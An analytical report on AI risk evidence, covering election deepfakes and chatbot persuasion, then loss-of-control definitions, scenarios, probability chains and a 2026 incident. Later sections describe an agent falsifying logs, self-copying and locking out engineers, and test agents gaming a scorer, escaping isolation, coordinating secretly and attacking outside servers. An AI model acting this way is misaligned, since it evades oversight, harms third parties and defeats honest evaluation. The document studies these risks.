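Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of 4 million voters see a fake video, 25% of those believe it, and 2% of the believers change their vote. That affects 4,000 votes. If they all switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 8,000 votes, or 0.2% of the vote. If they stay at home instead, it changes by 4,000. Either change could decide only a very close race.

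The last two shares also tend to be high in different groups of voters. People who already dislike a candidate will more readily believe a damaging recording, but they were never going to vote for that candidate. The candidate could lose supporters' votes, but supporters have more reason to doubt what they hear.

Some deepfakes can work even on viewers who know they are fake, by making a candidate look ridiculous as a cartoon does. Deepfakes might also make people doubt real recordings, which would be harmful even if it changed no votes.

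### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording began to spread on social media. It seemed to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussing how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made a rebuttal harder to spread. WIRED reported that Facebook's policy on manipulated media at the time covered fake video but not fake audio.

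Robert Fico's party, Smer, won 23% of the vote, and he became prime minister. Progressive Slovakia came second with 18%, about 148,000 votes behind. To account for that gap, the recording would have had to make about 74,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or make about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia voters stay at home or choose another party. Nobody has shown an effect close to that size.

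The recording should not have caused the mismatch between the result and the exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia first, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted. The mismatch still made some people suspicious of the result. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024 that commentators had overstated the deepfake's effect. They pointed to older causes, including politicians who had spread disinformation for years and low trust in institutions.

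The Slovak case is therefore good evidence that someone can release a convincing fake when it could do the most damage, and that it can spread. We don't know how many people believed the Slovak fake or how it affected the vote.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling Democrats to save their votes for November. The state attorney general's office estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

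The number of people reached is better documented here than in Slovakia, and it limits how large the effect could have been. If every call had reached a different Democrat and kept them at home, Biden would have lost at most 25,000 votes. He still won, as a write-in candidate, by more than 40 percentage points. No one has established how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

The call had a much clearer effect on regulators. Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). It later fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he meant the call to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A compiler could list the call as a documented attempt to suppress votes, but the legal response is not evidence that the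 attempt worked.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's case had the most serious outcome. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in early polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

The court annulled Romania's 2024 presidential election on grounds broader than the use of AI, though people often cite it as an election that AI overturned. The ruling mentions AI in a passage on the non-transparent use of digital technologies in the campaign. The judges found that the campaign had misled voters, had given one candidate an unfair advantage by exploiting social media algorithms, and had broken the rules on funding. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Declassified intelligence files described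 thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and payments to influencers who promoted him.

Listing the Romanian case under deepfakes would attribute the most severe outcome on record to a technique that the court did not blame for it. It counts as an AI case only if "AI" includes the algorithms that choose which videos people see. If so, the case belongs under manipulation of social media.

The judges annulled the election because they decided that the process had been unfair. That decision didn't require them to estimate what the result would otherwise have been, so we also can't infer from the annulment how many votes the campaign moved.

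### Reviews of the 2024 elections

Researchers had expected AI to cause trouble in the many elections held in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that December, examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of political deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, some politicians used AI to translate their own speeches or improve campaign material.

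For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone who knew Photoshop, and found that it was usually modest. This suggests that AI's marginal effect was small. The Biden robocall, for example, would have needed only a good impressionist. They also argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People share false stories that suit their existing views, and a crude fake often works as well as a polished one.

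However, the database contained only cases that journalists had noticed, so fakes that spread in private messages, or that nobody recognised as fake, would be missing. The low cost of one human-made fake also doesn't show that a thousand different ones would be cheap to make.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the American election, its researchers reported no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result, though they said data on its effects on voters was scarce. They also warned that deepfakes were inflaming political debate and making people less sure of what was real.

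Both reviews are fair evidence that AI did not produce the flood of effective fakes that some people predicted for 2024. But they describe that year's tools and habits, and campaigns behaved quite differently two years later.

### 2025 and the US midterms

The cases from 2025 were mostly isolated stunts. In Virginia, John Reid, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. In New York, former governor Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake ad aimed at an opponent in the mayoral race. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) notes that both targets won. Catherine Connolly also won in Ireland, with about 63% of the vote, days after a deepfake falsely announced her withdrawal.

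AI-made ads became an ordinary campaign expense in the 2026 midterms. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Spending passed $137 million by mid-October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final total at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle.

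That ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because it starts from a small base. It implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024. The advertising tracker AdImpact projected in 2025 that all midterm ad spending would reach $10.8 billion. AI-made ads accounted for slightly under 2% of that projected total.

Many of these ads were not deepfakes. The Wesleyan researchers counted any ad with AI visuals, and *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes many as humour or exaggeration. One showed the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman. Others were closer to deception. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, used AI to make a crowd look bigger. *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (eNCA, 2026) describes another ad in which a realistic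 fake of a US Senate candidate laughed at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

The Wesleyan team found ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's suspicions, and it says its totals are too low. This method is also more likely to pick up obvious fakes than subtle ones, so the share of harmless exaggeration in the sample may be too high. In September, 69% of the ads the team had found carried no disclaimer about AI, and these accounted for 78% of the spending.

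In May, strategists and experts thought AI-generated political ads appeared effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026). By the end of November, that assessment had reversed. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI after heavy losses. Republican candidates and groups had sponsored at least 80% of the ads. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

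The results rule out the idea that AI ads can overcome a bad year for a party. But they can't show that the ads had no effect, since a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without them. Campaigns also tend to spend most where they are in trouble, which would make even a useful ad look like a failure. A better test would compare similar areas that did and didn't get the ads, ideally with the ads assigned at random.

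A catalogue can easily blur the distinction between the existence of deepfakes and their effect. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), a March entry in its incident monitor, states in an AI-generated summary that the ads "are eroding voter trust and undermining democratic processes". The existence of the ads is well documented, but the summary presents their effect as equally certain, about seven months before the election.

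The table shows how far along the chain the evidence reaches in each case.

| Case | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak recording, 2023 | A damaging fake spread just before the vote | How many believed it, and whether votes changed |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | It reached thousands of voters | How many stayed at home; the winner did not change |
| Romania, 2024 | A court annulled the election over an unfair campaign | A deepfake that caused the annulment |
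| Connolly video, 2025 | A false withdrawal notice appeared on social media | Any sign that it cost her the election, which she won |
| Midterm ads, 2026 | Campaigns paid to show AI-made ads widely | A measured effect on votes |

### Persuasion by chatbot

The best experiments on AI and voters test conversations with chatbots rather than deepfakes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

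GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models tested, moved opinions by about 10.5 points in conversation, while a 200-word message it wrote moved them by about 7. In a one-month follow-up with another model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a model persuasive. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But it also reduced accuracy. For the newest version of GPT-4o in the study, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

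Extra training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's view most, and used it to choose what the chatbot said. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that didn't use this method. A campaign or a foreign government therefore wouldn't need the most advanced model to be persuasive.

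In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the American experiment, run before the 2024 presidential election, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by up to nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Researchers usually find smaller effects for video ads. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger, at about 10 points among opposition voters. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

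Effects may well be smaller in a real campaign. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they gave it their full attention for several minutes, whereas most voters can close the chat window. Opposing campaigns would also use chatbots against each other. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues on tailoring but not on interaction. A difference of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, which might explain the disagreement.

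The technology has kept improving. A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

A persuasive chatbot is a different risk from a deepfake, and a catalogue should list it separately. A deepfake is false evidence that something happened. It has to reach many people to matter, so journalists can find it, the person shown can deny it, and a platform can remove it. A chatbot offers arguments, which may be partly or entirely true. It can make a different case to each voter in private, leaving nothing public to debunk. Labels and takedowns would do little against it, and researchers would have to test the chatbots themselves or study records of conversations.

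The main limit on a chatbot's influence is how many voters talk to it about politics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose that all of them had used a chatbot that favoured the same candidate, and that each became four percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate over the main rival. The candidate's vote share would rise by 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 points, and the gap between the two would widen by 0.64 points. That could decide a very close race, but the assumptions are generous. Bode and Groome report that people mostly ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the election is, and much less often ask whom to vote for.

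Bengio and colleagues reached a similar position in the Safety Report. They found that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real-world manipulation, though documented, is not yet widespread. They stopped taking evidence before the midterms. The spread of AI ads since then shows that campaigns will pay for the technology once it is cheap and familiar, so the low use of persuasive chatbots today is a weak guide to how much campaigns will use them in 2028.

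### What vote counts miss

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023, before most of the elections described above, that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and that most people saw few of them because they got their news from mainstream sources. More fakes, or better ones, would therefore change little. The elections since then have largely supported their argument, and no one has produced good evidence that a deepfake changed the winner of a national election.

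The usual reply is that deepfakes can do harm that vote counts don't measure. If people stop trusting recordings, a politician caught on a genuine tape can call it a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Walker (2026) reports the same worry among experts before the midterms in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*.

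Experiments give some support for the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal gained support when participants had read about it in text, but mostly did not when participants had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now. In an earlier British experiment with about 2,000 people, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left viewers uncertain more often than it fooled them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

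AI chatbots may not be much help to voters who want to check a suspicious video. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots in 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

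The argument about trust is plausible but hard to disprove. Trust in politics and the media was falling in many countries before deepfakes existed, so a further fall doesn't show that AI caused it. Surveys of worry don't establish the cause either. In March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The poll measured what people feared, and some of that fear may come from warnings about deepfakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that such warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos.

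The same difficulty affects the British government's 2023 forecast that political risks would grow by 2025 to match digital ones such as fraud. Political risks do seem to have grown, although the sharpest rise in campaign use came a year later. The comparison with fraud can't be checked because there is no count of political harm to compare with fraud losses. No one has separated the effect of synthetic media on trust in government from everything else that lowers it. Researchers could at least track one part of the problem by showing the same genuine recordings to a new sample of voters each year and counting how many call them fake.

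## Breaking loss of control into claims that can be tested

The phrase "loss of control" covers everything from a coding agent deleting the wrong files to human extinction, so no single test can establish how likely it is. Anyone compiling a risk list has to split it into smaller claims before weighing the evidence.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss loss of control at length often don't establish what control is or what exactly people would lose. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, quotes a policy specialist who called the term "poorly defined to date". According to that paper, a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules is technically an example.

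### Four definitions

The UK government's 2023 discussion paper counts both people gradually handing decisions to AI systems and AI systems actively seeking influence as loss of control, and it sets no minimum level of damage. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Their chapter on loss of control covers only systems that actively undermine control.

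*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, counts both active undermining and passive handover as loss of control, provided there is "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reserves the term for events that are hard to contain and cost more than about $1.4 billion. It leaves out gradual disempowerment because the effects are too uncertain for the report's method.

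The table applies each definition to five events. The last three are hypothetical.

| Event | UK government | Bengio and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions | No | No | No | No |
| The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 | Arguably, for a short time | No, OpenAI regained control | No, the known losses were too small | No, but a possible early warning |
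| An AI system locks staff out of hospital and port networks, and engineers remove it slowly and at great cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there was no clear way back |
| People hand over economic decisions until they can't take them back | Yes | Yes by the wording, but mostly outside the chapter | Outside the study | Yes |
| An AI system that nobody can stop causes human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

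The definitions classify the mildest and worst events in the same way but differ on some of those in between. If a survey asked experts for the probability of "loss of control" without defining it, two of them could give very different numbers even if they agreed on how likely each event in the table was.

The judgement can also depend on when it is made, because "no clear path" describes what people know at the time, while "extremely costly" describes what recovery turns out to require. People could see no clear solution to an incident on Monday and find an inexpensive one by Thursday.

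### From a brief deviation to a lasting loss

Stix and colleagues began with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions from official or consensus documents. This left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage, using published figures for similar disasters or their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

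The team wanted to compare the scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt, including stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. For example, engineers might switch off an AI system within an hour, but a pandemic virus it had helped to make could keep spreading for years.

They arrived at three degrees:

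- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this group.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios are here.

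The $1.4 billion threshold between the first two comes from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which used $1 billion, before adjusting for inflation, for cyberattacks on data and $100 million for floods and earthquakes. The lower figure would not have reclassified any of the 12 scenarios, since even the cheapest would cost about $30 billion, but it could easily change how a real incident is classified.

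The line between a deviation and a lasting loss is weaker than it looks in the report's chart. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both scales. That works badly when an event does a lot of damage but ends quickly, or does little damage but is permanent. An AI model that copied itself onto thousands of computers and that nobody could remove would fall below the $1.4 billion line if it did only $10 million of damage, even though people would have lost control of it for good. The team lists such mismatches as a question for future research.

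They found that published scenarios cluster well above the line. This is useful evidence of what writers mean by loss of control, although writers have little reason to publish detailed stories about minor mishaps.

Other reports divide the range differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses graded warning levels, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible cases would not always end in extinction. Emergency planners can prepare a response to the costly cases but can only try to prevent the impossible ones, so the distinction is especially useful to them. There is no agreed point at which to act, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of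 Control Incidents* finds that companies' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response.

A risk catalogue would be better if it recorded the damage and the difficulty of recovery separately, and left the difficulty blank where nobody has estimated it.

### The sudden route

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each route as a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the sudden route, the hazard is an AI system far more intelligent than humans, the event is that it builds biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin, who also led the work on defining control, took this scenario from fiction and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic.

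People who argue for the sudden route usually don't spell out the physical steps. They rely mainly on two general ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so its intelligence would not make it benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. Together they imply that a very capable system might resist people even if its goal had nothing to do with power.

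As a less extreme example, suppose a cloud-computing company trains an AI agent to avoid interruptions and then puts it in charge of the company's servers.

1. The agent is capable enough to run the whole network without help.
2. It has learned to avoid every interruption, including the pauses engineers need to inspect it. Nobody intended this.
3. It has administrator passwords because its job requires them.
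4. It postpones an inspection and alters the logs, so the engineers notice nothing.
5. By the time they do notice, it has copied itself to other machines and locked them out.
6. Hospitals and banks that depend on the servers stop working.

This agent does not need superhuman intelligence, and the company gave it most of its power through an ordinary business decision. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same agent would be much less dangerous if it only answered customers' questions about opening hours.

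Chin compares the sudden route to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition increased its share of the vote. The coup shows that an established government can quickly lose control to a capable group with different aims. It is a weak guide to how an AI system could do the same, because the generals already had weapons and soldiers. An AI system would have to acquire something comparable, or people would have to provide it.

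### The gradual route

In Chin's gradual route, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. This could happen without any single system resisting human control. People could even welcome each step, which makes the hazard hard to remove at its source.

The UK government's paper explains why the steps might be hard to reverse. An organisation first lets an AI system make some decisions because it is cheaper than people or at least as good. Competition pushes others to do the same. As more of the economy comes to depend on these systems, and the systems change it in ways people don't fully understand, restoring human control becomes more expensive and riskier. Many people might see what was happening and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change.

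If every bank left its loan decisions to AI for 20 years, for example, the directors would still have the legal right to overrule the system. But they might have no loan officers left, and switching the system off would mean nobody could get a mortgage.

People may also check AI systems' work less as they delegate more to them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

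Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This happened in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for the gradual route. One very large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. No algorithm had taken over the market, but traders had spent years automating it, and for a few minutes it produced a result none of them wanted. Because shares rebounded so quickly, the crash is a poor precedent for a lasting loss of control.

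Such a broad definition includes much that isn't new. Chin and colleagues accept that these losses have long been possible, so we would learn little about advanced AI from counting them. They also stress that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level. A bank's directors, for example, might control its lending policy but not individual loans. A testable claim about the gradual route therefore has to specify who is losing control, and of what.

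Researchers could test such a claim without waiting for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A bank could switch off its AI lending system for one day a year and record how many applications its staff handled correctly. If the results got worse every year, that would be evidence that the bank was losing the ability to make lending decisions without AI.

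### The chain of conditions

The first three steps in the cloud-computing example are the conditions that Bengio and colleagues name: capability, propensity and opportunity. The other three complete a general chain for the sudden route. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(misaligned behaviour) × P(access) × P(detection fails) × P(recovery fails) × P(harm at scale)

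Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier conditions are met. The figures below are invented and apply to one hypothetical future AI system over its working life.

| Link | Claim to test | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system could resist competent people who were trying to stop it | 80% |
| Misaligned behaviour | It acts against what its developer and users intend | 30% |
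| Access | It has, or can gain, the resources and permissions to do serious damage | 50% |
| Detection fails | Nobody notices in time | 40% |
| Recovery fails | People who notice cannot stop it or what it has set off | 25% |
| Harm at scale | The damage passes the catalogue's threshold for catastrophe | 50% |

The product is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. If better emergency plans cut the chance that recovery fails from 25% to 5%, the product drops to 0.12%. Becoming certain about capability only raises it to 0.75%. A sceptic who puts capability at 1% and accepts every other figure gets 0.0075%. Someone certain about capability and this sceptic therefore differ by a factor of 100 because of one link, and finding out which link people disagree on saves time.

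The result also depends on whether the chain describes one system or many. If each system had a 0.6% probability of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe among 100 such systems would be about 45%, assuming their failures were independent. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, since many of the systems could be copies of the same model with the same flaws.

The links within one chain aren't independent either. A more capable system is more useful, so people will tend to give it more access, and it may also be better at hiding from monitors and resisting shutdown. Multiplying figures for average systems would miss this. Suppose the hypothetical system is equally likely to belong to a careful company or a careless one. At the careful company, detection fails 10% of the time and recovery 5%. At the careless one, the figures are 70% and 45%. The averages are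 still 40% and 25%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives a 10% chance that both fail. But the true chance is:

(10% × 5% + 70% × 45%) ÷ 2 = 16%

If the other links stay the same, the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.6% to 0.96%, even though neither average has changed. The connection can also lower the probability. If a system misbehaves early and obviously, its owners may restrict its access before it can do much harm. The two routes are also connected, because an AI system would gain influence more easily if people had already handed over many decisions.

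An analyst can make almost any risk look small by dividing it into enough steps, because ten conditions that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of only 11%. The usual mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For example, monitors that catch 95% of clumsy misbehaviour might catch far less from a system that has already shown it can recognise them.

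Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into a "state of vulnerability" and a catalyst. The state of vulnerability exists when an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a disaster. The catalyst, which sets the disaster off, can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning an error that involves no unintended aim. A complete chain of claims would therefore need a second version in which malfunction replaces misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that a society that stays vulnerable should expect to lose control eventually, because nobody can rule out malfunctions.

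That conclusion is too strong. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to only about 10% over a century. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never pass 2%. Eventual loss of control is near-certain only if the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough, and the team expressly gives no estimate of likelihood.

Most tests of AI models address only part of the chain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight properties to look for: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong aim from training), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. The paper does not model how these would combine. All eight are properties of the AI system, whereas access,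 detection and recovery depend heavily on the people around it. A company could test those three by auditing permissions and holding shutdown drills.

### Does an AI system need goals of its own?

A common objection is that today's AI systems don't want anything. A language model produces text that resembles its training data, so a model that threatens an engineer in a test may only be continuing a familiar story about a rebellious computer. If so, calling the model a schemer is misleading, and there is no determined adversary, which the sudden route to loss of control seems to require.

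The objection has some scientific support. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers still largely don't know what coherent goals today's most advanced systems have, if any. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about deception experiments, where a model might be pursuing a goal or only matching patterns in an artificial prompt.

Harmful behaviour doesn't require an inner wish. Chin makes this point about the sudden route, which requires an AI system to be competent at making and carrying out plans but not to intend the result. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities entirely by what a system does, without assuming it is conscious. A person can also supply the aim. The Singapore Consensus mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Such an agent could be hard to remove whether or not it "wants" to survive.

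This is a good answer to the claim that systems without goals can't be dangerous, but goals still matter. A system that malfunctions at random probably won't adapt when engineers block it, while one that behaves as if it has a stable aim may try another way to achieve it, which makes detection and recovery more likely to fail. So evidence of a single harmful act doesn't establish the later links in the chain.

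Researchers can investigate this difference without settling what goals, if any, a model has. They can reword a test so that it no longer resembles a story about a rogue AI, remove any instruction to succeed at all costs, and block the first method the model tries. If the behaviour disappears, the original result was probably a product of the prompt. If the model keeps finding new ways to the same unintended result across many settings, engineers would have to plan for it as they would for a persistent opponent.

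## Weighing the evidence on loss of control

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence on loss of control came from staged experiments and argument. That year, AI agents from two companies broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. Someone compiling a risk list can now check most of the conditions in the chain against real events. The best documented event is the break-in at Hugging Face.

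### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. It left out some of the safeguards it applies to public models because it wanted to find the upper limit of what the models it was testing could do.

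Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced about 1,200 agents that used the resulting message board. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran most or all of the rest.

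OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The later investigation found that their main reason was to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours, the models had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

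The table shows who noticed the agents' activity, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage the agents caused, and its repairs happen to wipe the board |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another board and get back online |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
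| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other online services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

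OpenAI blamed four patterns: cheating, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. One agent paused because attacking an outside company seemed to go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack soon joined in.

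OpenAI also found that training the research model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during training. Missing safeguards mattered too. In later tests, when OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, their tendency to break into surrounding systems fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI testing organisation METR and one for the safety group Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI. However, OpenAI restricted their inquiry mainly to 7–13 July and could redact non-public information. They had six days on site and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. Their account of what the agents did is well supported by messages and logs, but their explanation of why the agents did it is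 less certain. They were not asked to find out how the behaviour arose in training.

### Loss of control or a failed test

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers described the incident as the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

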